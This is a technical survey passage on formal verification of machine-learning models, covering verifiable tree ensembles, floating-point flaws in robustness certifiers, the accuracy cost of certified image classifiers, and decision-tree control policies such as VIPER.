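Counting the input combinations that a decision tree accepts is fast because each leaf covers a known number of them. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a leaf reached after three questions covers $2^{17}$, or 131,072, combinations, and a program only has to add up the totals for the accepting leaves. In a linear model, many combinations of facts can just reach the threshold, and there may be no quick way to count them. But a program can easily find the smallest set of facts that settles a linear model's decision by starting with those that contribute most to it. In a tree, the facts on the path to the leaf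 settle the decision, but a smaller set may do so too.

These are worst-case results, and counting is often easier than that for linear models. Barceló and colleagues show that it is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, as in most scorecards, and that it can be approximated quickly for any weights. For networks, the hardness results hold even with only a few layers.

### Tree ensembles designed for fast proofs

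Many of the most accurate models for tabular data are ensembles of trees, and checking their robustness is NP-complete even though checking one tree is fast. Calzavara and colleagues explain why with an example in which an input has the value 11 and may change by up to 2. One of three trees gives the wrong answer if the value falls to 10 or below, and another does if it rises above 12. No value makes both trees wrong, so the majority vote stays correct. Checking a large ensemble means working out which of a huge number of possible failures can occur together.

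Their restriction removes these conflicts. If the specification allows changes of up to $k$, then any two thresholds for the same input in different trees must be more than $2k$ apart. From any starting value, permitted changes to an input can then cross its thresholds in at most one tree, so the changes that fool separate trees can always be combined. For an ensemble of 101 trees, the program finds the smallest change that fools each tree, takes the 51 smallest and checks whether their combination stays within the limit. With $N$ nodes and $m$ trees, the running time grows only as $N+m\log m$.

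The restriction makes training harder instead. Selecting a given number of compatible trees from an ordinary forest is NP-hard, and in practice almost any two trees conflict because they use the same thresholds on the same important inputs. The training program therefore picks trees with few conflicts and moves their thresholds apart.

On a test using 101 trees of depth six to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, the new program checked every test image in 129 seconds total, using 0.03 gigabytes of memory. An established program for ordinary forests took 14,448 seconds and failed on 190 images. Even with ten minutes for each image, it could not finish checking 166 of them.

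The table shows how the restriction affected accuracy for ensembles of that size. The last two columns give the share of test cases that the ensemble classified correctly and would still classify correctly after any permitted change, up to the largest size tested.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, restricted (smallest change) | Accuracy, restricted (largest change) | Correct and stable, ordinary | Correct and stable, restricted |
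|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99% | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| T-shirts and dresses | 96% | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | 98% | 89% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 94% | 91% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

These results directly measure the accuracy lost to the restriction, which ranges from 0 to 10 percentage points. Proofs about larger changes reduce accuracy more because they require thresholds that are further apart. Under attack, however, the restricted ensembles are more accurate on all four tasks.

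The malware result is the least favourable to the restriction. An ordinary forest of 25 shallower trees was also 88% accurate, so the restriction cancelled the benefit of using more and deeper trees. The established program also checked the large ordinary forest on this task at one second per file, and any uncertainty was too small to appear in the reported figures. The restriction therefore reduced accuracy by 10 points to guarantee that checking is always fast, although proofs were already available without it.

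The comparison also used random forests, which are often weaker than boosted trees. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the restriction to boosted trees and reports that the restricted models reach state-of-the-art accuracy on public data sets and are still quick to check. Both methods prove only that a model is robust around given inputs.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verification programs assume a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.01 to a million gives exactly a million, because the format has too few digits to hold the sum. Subtracting the million then leaves zero instead of 0.01.

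*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) used this effect to defeat a certifier whose code had been formally verified. The certifier bounds how fast a network's output scores can change and compares that bound with the winning class's lead. Murray took a network that recognises handwritten digits, added a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and made the next layer subtract the excess. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but rounding errors grew about a million-fold. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered the network's answer. Similar changes to networks that classify clothing and small colour photographs produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively.

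The same search found no false certificates on the original networks at the usual sizes of change. Murray found some for changes of around a millionth or less, which hardly matter in practice. The danger is greatest when a network's supplier has a reason to deceive the person checking it, as a company facing regulation might.

Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding, so it approves fewer inputs. On five of six networks, the share of approved test cases fell by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, for small colour photographs, it fell by 27.2 points, from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the actual rounding errors before deployment raised it to 33.0%. With 64-bit numbers the share did not fall, and with 16-bit numbers the certifier approved no inputs.

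α,β-CROWN is among the programs that Murray lists as assuming exact arithmetic. The 2026 competition partly dealt with the problem by rerunning every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample violated the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it couldn't overturn another program's proof.

Simple models largely avoid this difficulty. A decision tree only compares stored numbers with thresholds, and a scorecard with whole-number points adds them exactly.

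### Harms that nobody specified

The repaired braking tree meets its specification and can still cause a crash. If an obstacle is four metres away and the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s, leaf 2 now holds the speed, and the vehicle reaches the obstacle two seconds later. A second specification, "always brake when the obstacle is under five metres away", would expose the fault. But someone has to think of adding it, and a proof about which action the tree chooses covers what happens over time only if the specification does.

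Kohler and colleagues say that designing specifications to cover every risk is an open problem. To compare verification times, they instead generated 500 random specifications for each task. The same difficulty arises for models that use tables of records. A lender can prove that a missed payment never improves an applicant's score, but someone has to specify a separate test to find out whether the model is using postcodes as a stand-in for race.

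For images, people can often name the harm but can't define it in terms of pixels. One workaround in the competition joins two networks and checks them as one. The first takes a distance and four numbers that control the scenery, and generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at that distance. The second estimates the distance from the picture. It is then easy to specify that the estimate must be close to the distance given to the first network. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, and real roads may look different.

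The competition's text benchmark represents sentences as lists of 30 numbers. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generated rephrasings of each question, drew the smallest box around the resulting points and asked for a proof that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The box may miss other rephrasings and may include sentences with a different meaning. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

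The braking tree was easy to specify because its input was a distance. If a camera and a neural network supply that distance, the proof about the tree remains valid. But the vehicle may still accelerate towards an obstacle 4 metres away because the network has estimated the distance as 12 metres.

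## The accuracy cost of image classifiers with proven robustness

Since about 2018, researchers have built image classifiers with proven robustness to tiny changes in a picture, and they routinely report the classifiers' accuracy. These networks are neither small nor readable, so the results show how much accuracy networks lose when they are restricted only to make proofs possible.

### The property and two kinds of accuracy

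A digital picture is a list of numbers, usually three per pixel, each with 256 possible levels. If the numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255. For a picture $x_0$ with the correct label $y$, the specification is

$$\max_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=y$$

At $\varepsilon=2/255$, each number in the image may independently rise or fall by up to two levels. People barely notice such changes, but attack programs can find ones that fool ordinary networks.

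Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change to the picture alters the answer. Accuracy under attack is at least as high as certified accuracy, because an attack program can't find a harmful change where a valid proof rules one out, and it may miss harmful changes elsewhere.

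Most results are for three sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, TinyImageNet has 200 kinds at 64 by 64, and ImageNet has 1,000 kinds in larger pictures.

### Interval bounds on two neurons

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method of proving the property that requires the least computation. It works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. For a weighted sum of the pixels, the range is centered on the value for the original picture and extends on each side by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

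Take a picture with only two numbers, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, and a network with two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\ x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\ x_1-x_2)$$

The correct class leads the other class by $h_1-h_2$, so the answer is right as long as this lead is positive.

| | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Range of $h_1$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Range of $h_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 |
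| Lead according to IBP | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.2 to 1.5 |
| True range of the lead | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.3 |

IBP proves that the answer is safe for the smaller change. The answer is also safe for the larger change, but IBP can't prove it because its lower limit of −0.2 combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.35$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=0.85$, and $x_1$ can't have both values at once.

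A single neuron, $\max(0,\ 2x_2)$, can replace both neurons. It gives the same lead whenever $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, as it is in this picture. For $\varepsilon=0.25$, IBP gives a range of exactly 0.3 to 1.3, which completes the proof. Two networks can therefore give the same answers, and so be equally accurate, while IBP can prove the property for only one of them. The purpose of training for proof is to find networks of that kind.

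### Training networks that programs can verify

Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training picture and lowers the loss on the altered version. Certified training lowers the loss that would result if every score took its worst value within the calculated bounds. The true worst-case loss lies between the last two:

$$L_{\text{attack}}\ \le\ L_{\text{worst}}\ \le\ L_{\text{IBP}}$$

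De Palma measured how hard it is to prove that adversarially trained networks are robust by giving a verification program up to 600 seconds for each of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. For perturbations of up to 2/255, the program proved robustness for 1.2% of the pictures, although the network withstood a strong set of attacks on 73% of the full test set. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the program proved robustness for none of the pictures.

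In practice, training with IBP has worked best, even though its bounds are the loosest and so the furthest from the true worst case. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, so small steps that should lower it often don't. Training with IBP, unlike training with tighter bounds, also changes the network until the loose bounds become fairly tight, as in the one-neuron version above.

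Pure IBP training goes too far, however. The calculated ranges widen with every layer, and to keep them narrow the training program gives up connections that would have improved accuracy. Newer methods therefore mix the two losses:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 0.0005 and 0.05, so the bounds never had more than 5% of the weight. As they lowered $\alpha$, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. A related method, SABR, applies IBP to a small region around the altered picture instead of the whole permitted region. With both methods, the training loss no longer guarantees robustness, so a slower verification program must prove it afterwards.

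The latest improvement trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. De Palma's method brings the network's internal features closer to the teacher's, and the method of Melis and colleagues does the same for its output probabilities.

### Accuracy in 2026

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several existing methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The table combines some of their results with those of the teacher-based methods. For comparison, the last column gives figures for ordinary networks that Bunzel (2026) collected in *VanillaBench*. For CIFAR-10, this column shows the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common small network, and the best result on a public leaderboard. For ImageNet, it shows the leaderboard's median and best results on full-size pictures. All figures are percentages.

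| Data set and $\varepsilon$ | Results from | Standard | Certified | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 | 65.1 | 93.0–99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 82.0 | 64.1 | 93.0–99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7 | 35.8 | 93.0–99.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.8 | 30.7 | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | De Palma | 43.8 | 27.9 | – |
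| ImageNet at 64 by 64, 1/255 | De Palma | 28.6 | 14.1 | 82.6–91.0 |

On CIFAR-10, a guarantee at 2/255 therefore lowers standard accuracy by 11 to 20 percentage points, and one at 8/255 by about 40 to 45. The ImageNet gap is partly due to the shrunken pictures, which contain less detail. On handwritten digits, the loss is almost zero. A network that Melis and colleagues trained for changes of up to 0.3, or about 76 levels, had a standard accuracy of 98.9%, compared with 99.4% for its adversarially trained teacher, and a certified accuracy of 94.0%.

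Careless tuning had made the loss of accuracy look larger than it is. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark. For CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, they raised standard accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255 to 76.3%, from 67.6% in an earlier comparison, and certified accuracy to 60.9%, from 57.1%.

Another common practice makes the cost look smaller. Researchers in this field usually choose their settings by checking results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they instead chose settings using images held out from the training data, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse, so the accuracies in the table are somewhat too high.

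### Robustness without proof

A classifier that resists small changes to its input may lose accuracy even without a proof of robustness. Bunzel measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, by comparing each model's standard accuracy with the best ordinary result and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Data set and permitted change | Models | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to same or similar design |
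|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), 8/255 per number | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The gap to the best model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model usually has a better design and sometimes more training data. Comparing models of similar design is fairer but imprecise, because about half the models had no published figure for exactly the same design. When only exact matches are counted, the mean gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

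The accuracy of all 186 models under attack was measured with AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs. These tests don't prove robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four failed. Requiring proof lowers accuracy further, and De Palma's comparison of student networks with their teachers gives an estimate of how much. Students and teachers have the same seven-layer design, but only the students are trained to be provably robust.

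| Data set and $\varepsilon$ | Standard accuracy, tested only | Standard accuracy, trained for proof | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% | 81.6% | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% | 55.1% | 23.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% | 43.8% | 3.4 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64, 1/255 | 40.3% | 28.2% | 12.1 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, proven robustness lowers accuracy by about three times the 7.6 points that Bunzel found for robustness without proof. This comparison still understates the difference between what developers can test and what they can prove, because models that are only tested can be much larger. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and withstands the attacks on 75.3% of pictures.

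Almost all of the accuracy loss occurs during training, which shapes the network so that current verifiers can prove its robustness. Little occurs in the final check. The network that Melis and colleagues trained for perturbations of 8/255 withstood AutoAttack on 36.7% of pictures and had proofs for 35.8%. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 0.9 points to its certified accuracy, and at 2/255 at most 3.3 points. A verifier that could handle adversarially trained networks would make most of the accuracy loss unnecessary.

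### Networks with a built-in limit on change

Another approach limits how much the network's output can change for any input. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Kr$. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of $f(x)$. The sign then can't change unless the input moves by at least

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

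If $f(x)=0.3$ and $K=1$, every change of less than 0.3 is safe. The proof takes a single run of the network, however large the network is.

The difficulty is finding a small enough $K$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid limit, but ten layers that can each double a distance give $K=1{,}024$, even if the whole network never stretches a distance that much. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of work on these "certifiable-by-design" networks.

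Networks built from orthogonal matrices stayed small until recently, because keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is slow. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them up to two billion weights. Their training program moves each matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices and uses a fast approximation for the small steps that large networks need. They also dropped convolutions, the operations that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the picture's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture and perhaps reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with a shift of some channels by one position.

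The guarantees measure change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a picture's numbers. A distance of 36/255 allows one number to move by 36 levels, or all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture to move by about 0.65 levels each. The results below use this measure, so they aren't comparable with those for changes per pixel.

| Data set | Weights | Permitted distance | Standard | Certified |
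|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra generated pictures | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The larger CIFAR-10 network almost matches the 93.0% accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18, but it has far more weights and was trained on additional images. Its guarantee is also narrow, with certified accuracy falling to 55.8% at three times the distance. On ImageNet, the standard accuracy of 57.0% is 26 points below the leaderboard's median.

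Larger networks are more accurate. When Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide and tested it on 400 of the ImageNet categories, standard accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a distance of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. The improvement over earlier work is less clear. At a distance of 36/255 on ImageNet, an earlier network with 86 million weights, trained on extra generated images, had a certified accuracy of 40.7%, only half a point less than LipNeXt with two billion weights. The formula for the guarantee also ignores rounding, which Murray exploited, even though the networks train with 16-bit numbers.

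Lipschitz networks can also guarantee robustness when each pixel can change by up to a set limit. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the best of these networks, SortNet, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 35.8% for the best IBP-trained network. SortNet's standard accuracy is also slightly higher. With a limit of 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.9%, about eight points lower than the best IBP-trained network's.

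### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can give a guarantee for almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer would win at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the answer can't change within a distance of

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

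where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the safe distance is 0.32. Doubling the noise doubles this distance if $p$ stays the same, but noisier pictures are harder to classify.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists results showing that more noise lowers standard accuracy but allows guarantees at larger distances. With the original method on CIFAR-10, raising the noise from $\sigma=0.25$ to $\sigma=0.5$ lowers standard accuracy from 75.3% to 65.2%. At $\sigma=0.25$, certified accuracy is 60.2% at a distance of 0.25 but zero at a distance of 1, where $\sigma=0.5$ still gives 23.2%. A later version that adapts the noise reaches 84.1% standard accuracy and 67.3% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.25. LipNeXt with extra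 images reaches a similar certified accuracy, 68.6%, at a slightly larger distance of 0.28, and its guarantee doesn't depend on chance.

Smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee because nobody can run the classifier on every possible noisy copy. A program estimates $p$ from a sample and may overestimate it. Hu and colleagues write that existing methods usually keep the rate of false guarantees below 0.1%, which they still consider too high for security-critical uses. The classifier must also run thousands or tens of thousands of times for each picture, so most researchers have tested the method on at most 1,000 pictures. Reducing the risk of a false guarantee takes even more runs.

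Dhar and colleagues report better results for their method, which combines smoothing with limits on each part of the network. But their argument for the guarantee has a gap. They show that each block can at most double a distance and conclude that a stack of blocks can also at most double it. Without further conditions, a stack of ten blocks could multiply the distance by 1,024.

### Whether the cost is inherent

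Robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy on some kinds of data. Bunzel cites an analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose that one strong clue indicates the correct class 90% of the time, and that 100 faint clues each have an average of 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the faint clues has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on it. An attacker who can move each clue by 0.6 can make that average point to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong clue, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

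Photographs may be different. People recognise the objects in them and barely notice changes of a few levels, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier is possible. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that such a classifier exists if almost all examples of each class lie in a small region and few examples of any class fall within twice the permitted distance of another class's region. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find these regions for real photographs. Emmanouilidis and colleagues calculate them for data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, and use a large pretrained network to turn pictures into data of roughly that form.

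*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites theoretical results that point in opposite directions on whether requiring proof must reduce accuracy. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for every continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as desired and has IBP ranges as close as desired to the function's true ranges. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that IBP can't prove.

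The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues start with a function and then choose a network that suits IBP, while Mirman and colleagues start with a network and then choose a specification that IBP cannot prove. The result from Baader and colleagues matters more to a developer with one specification in mind. It means that networks suited to IBP need not be limited in what they can express, so of the two parts of the cost that Dziugaite and colleagues described, the loss would come from the search. But the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. That network might be enormous, and perhaps no known training method can find it.

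Results from the past six years fit this reading at small values of $\varepsilon$. Each entry below gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. The middle column shows what Kaulen and colleagues achieved by properly tuning the same older method.

| Data set and $\varepsilon$ | Older method, as published | Same method, retuned in 2026 | Highest certified accuracy from IBP-based training, 2026 |
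|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.5 / 54.0 (2020) | 76.8 / 59.9 | 79.2 / 65.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.9 / 17.9 (2021) | 34.2 / 20.8 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9 / 35.0 (2021) | 52.6 / 35.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |

At the two smaller perturbation sizes, better methods and better tuning raised certified accuracy by 11 to 13 points without lowering standard accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by less than one point in five years. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at that size. SortNet, which uses a different design, leads them by more than four points, which is consistent with that explanation.

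The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed faster when robustness does not have to be proven. In Bunzel's collection, the mean standard accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet models rose from 60.3% for those published in 2020 to 77.4% for 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 90.2% to 91.0%. The mean gap therefore shrank from about 30 points to 14. Some of that gain came from newer network designs, which would be at least as hard to verify as the old ones.

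## Control policies simple enough to verify

A controller often needs only a few numbers, such as the position and speed of each joint of a robot, whereas a photograph contains thousands. Small decision trees and linear formulas can therefore control many simulated machines, although the best neural networks get about twice the reward on some of them. Proving what a controller will eventually do also requires a mathematical model of its surroundings, which may be harder to get than a small policy.

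### States, actions and mistakes that build up

At each step of a control task, the policy receives the current state, usually a list of numbers, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the policy is doing. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, the policy moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and the policy gets a point for each step the pole stays up. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much total reward as possible.

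A classifier that mislabels one photograph is no worse on the next, but a policy's mistake changes the states that follow. Suppose a small policy imitates a good one and makes one mistake per 1,000 steps, in a task with 200 steps and a point for each. It averages only 0.2 mistakes per run. If each mistake ends the run, however, it loses up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{200}0.001\,t\approx 20$$

points on average. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this loss. Even a mistake that doesn't end the run can lead to states that the good policy never visited, so the small policy has no examples of what to do there.

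A specification can concern a single action, like the one for the braking tree. A specification about what eventually happens also needs a rule $f$ for how actions change the state. The policy $\pi$ and its environment then form one system,

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\pi(s_t)),$$

and a verification program has to show that no permitted starting state ever leads to an unsafe one.

If chance plays a part, the program calculates probabilities instead. Suppose a robot keeps trying to cross a ledge, and each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, leaves the robot where it was 20% of the time and makes it fall 10% of the time. The probability $p$ that it eventually falls satisfies $p=0.1+0.2p$, so $p=0.125$. The policy would violate a 12% limit on the probability of falling, although a single attempt would not. If the real ledge is more slippery than the model assumes, the calculated probability is wrong even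 though the program made no error.

### Linear policies for simulated robots

The simplest policies for continuous control are linear. Each action is a weighted sum of the state variables, so a policy is a table of weights. The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 state variables and six motors, so its linear policy has 102 weights.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained simple control policies without neural networks. Their program starts with all weights at zero. It picks a random change to the weights, runs the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and compares the rewards. After trying many changes, it moves the weights towards those that helped. The best versions also rescale each state variable using its average and spread, and ignore the least successful changes.

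The table shows how the linear policies and soft actor-critic, the strongest neural method in this comparison, performed after equal amounts of simulated experience. Mania and colleagues read the soft actor-critic figures off published graphs.

| Simulated robot | Linear policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
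| Half-cheetah | 5,024 | about 11,500 |

Linear policies were therefore competitive on three robots and earned less than half the network's reward on the fourth. On a more complicated humanoid robot, a linear policy averaged a reward of over 11,500, which Mania and colleagues say was the highest reported until then. But training was unreliable. When they repeated it from 100 random starting points, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on the walker.

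High rewards also didn't guarantee sensible movement. In some training runs, the humanoid learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards. Under the usual scoring, it could earn almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps, so Mania and colleagues counted only scores above 6,000 as success. Proving that a policy avoids such behaviour would require specifying the behaviour separately from the reward.

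### VIPER: copying a network into a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses decision trees because existing programs can prove properties of them. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so the paper's method, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then trains a tree to imitate it.

Copying every action equally well would waste the tree's few questions, because many actions hardly matter. VIPER therefore uses two values from the network. $V(s)$ is the total reward to expect if the network acts from state $s$ onwards. $Q(s,a)$ is the total if something else first takes action $a$ and the network then takes over. The difference $V(s)-Q(s,a)$ is the price of taking $a$. Bastani and colleagues prove that these prices add up exactly to the tree's shortfall:

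$$V^{\text{network}}(s_0)-V^{\text{tree}}(s_0)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_t,\pi_{\text{tree}}(s_t))\big]$$

The average is over the states that the tree itself visits. A tree can therefore disagree with the network often and still perform as well, but a single disagreement at a critical moment can make it fail completely.

The method works as follows.

1. Let the network play, and record each state together with the network's action.
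2. Draw a new sample from these records, choosing each state with a probability proportional to $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, the price of the worst possible action there.
3. Train a tree on the sample with CART.
4. Let the new tree play. Record the states it reaches and the action the network would have taken in each, and add them to the earlier records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best in validation.

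In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move might lose 0.05 points when the ball is far away and a full point when it is about to pass the paddle. VIPER would then include the second state 20 times as often. Step 4 deals with accumulating mistakes by giving the tree examples from the situations those mistakes create.

For Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds and produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as the network did. The state was seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen image. DAGGER, an earlier method that treats all mistakes alike, needed 7,967 nodes for the same result.

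Even the smaller tree is too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always list the rules behind a particular action of a VIPER tree but can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves. Later trees for verification are even larger. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with 50 inputs and about 1,800 questions for each agent.

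### What the proofs about VIPER's trees cover

Bastani and colleagues had no mathematical model of the real Pong program, so they couldn't prove that their tree would never lose. They could only check its robustness, meaning how far the state can change before the tree's action changes. This took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a verification program for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Kohler and colleagues point out that the comparison also reflects differences between the two verification programs.

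To prove more, Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball moves in straight lines and bounces without losing speed. Within each region of states, the ball's movement and the tree's action follow simple linear rules, so a standard logic solver can analyse them together. They specified that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen must always return there within a fixed number of steps. If this holds for every such starting state, it holds again after each return, so the policy never loses.

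A tree with 31 nodes had earned the maximum reward in all 50 test games, but the verification program found a case where it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail in that case, so copying it into a tree had introduced a fault that the tests missed. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and found that a slightly longer paddle also fixed the problem. For both repairs, the program then proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

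The proofs for cart-pole were more limited. A tree with a single question kept the pole up for all 200 steps in tests, but the proof covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of how the pole moves. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole return to their resting position after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, even though both earned perfect rewards, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. They had to train a new tree from a controller designed for stability, which they proved stable for starting values within 0.03 of the resting position, again using an approximate model.

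### Mazes: a proof that a shallow optimal tree exists

VIPER can find a good tree for a particular task, but it can't show in advance that one exists. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that one does for a family of mazes. A maze has $d$ dimensions and $k$ obstacles, all of them boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The policy moves one unit at a time along one axis, and its aim is to reach a fixed goal in as few moves as possible. The theorem says that some decision tree with a depth of at most a constant times

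$$\log k+2^d$$

takes a shortest route from every starting point. Its questions may compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, which ordinary trees can't do.

The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Lines extended from the sides of every obstacle across the whole maze, plus two more lines through the goal, divide the maze into rectangles that are each completely free or blocked. From any point in a free rectangle, the policy can reach any of that rectangle's corners without hitting anything. Since the policy moves only horizontally and vertically, many routes have the same length, and Mansour and colleagues show that at least one shortest route goes from corner to corner. A route-finding program therefore needs to calculate distances to the goal only from the corners. The tree first finds the current rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines. For each of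 the rectangle's four corners, it then adds the distance to the corner and the distance from there to the goal, and compares the totals.

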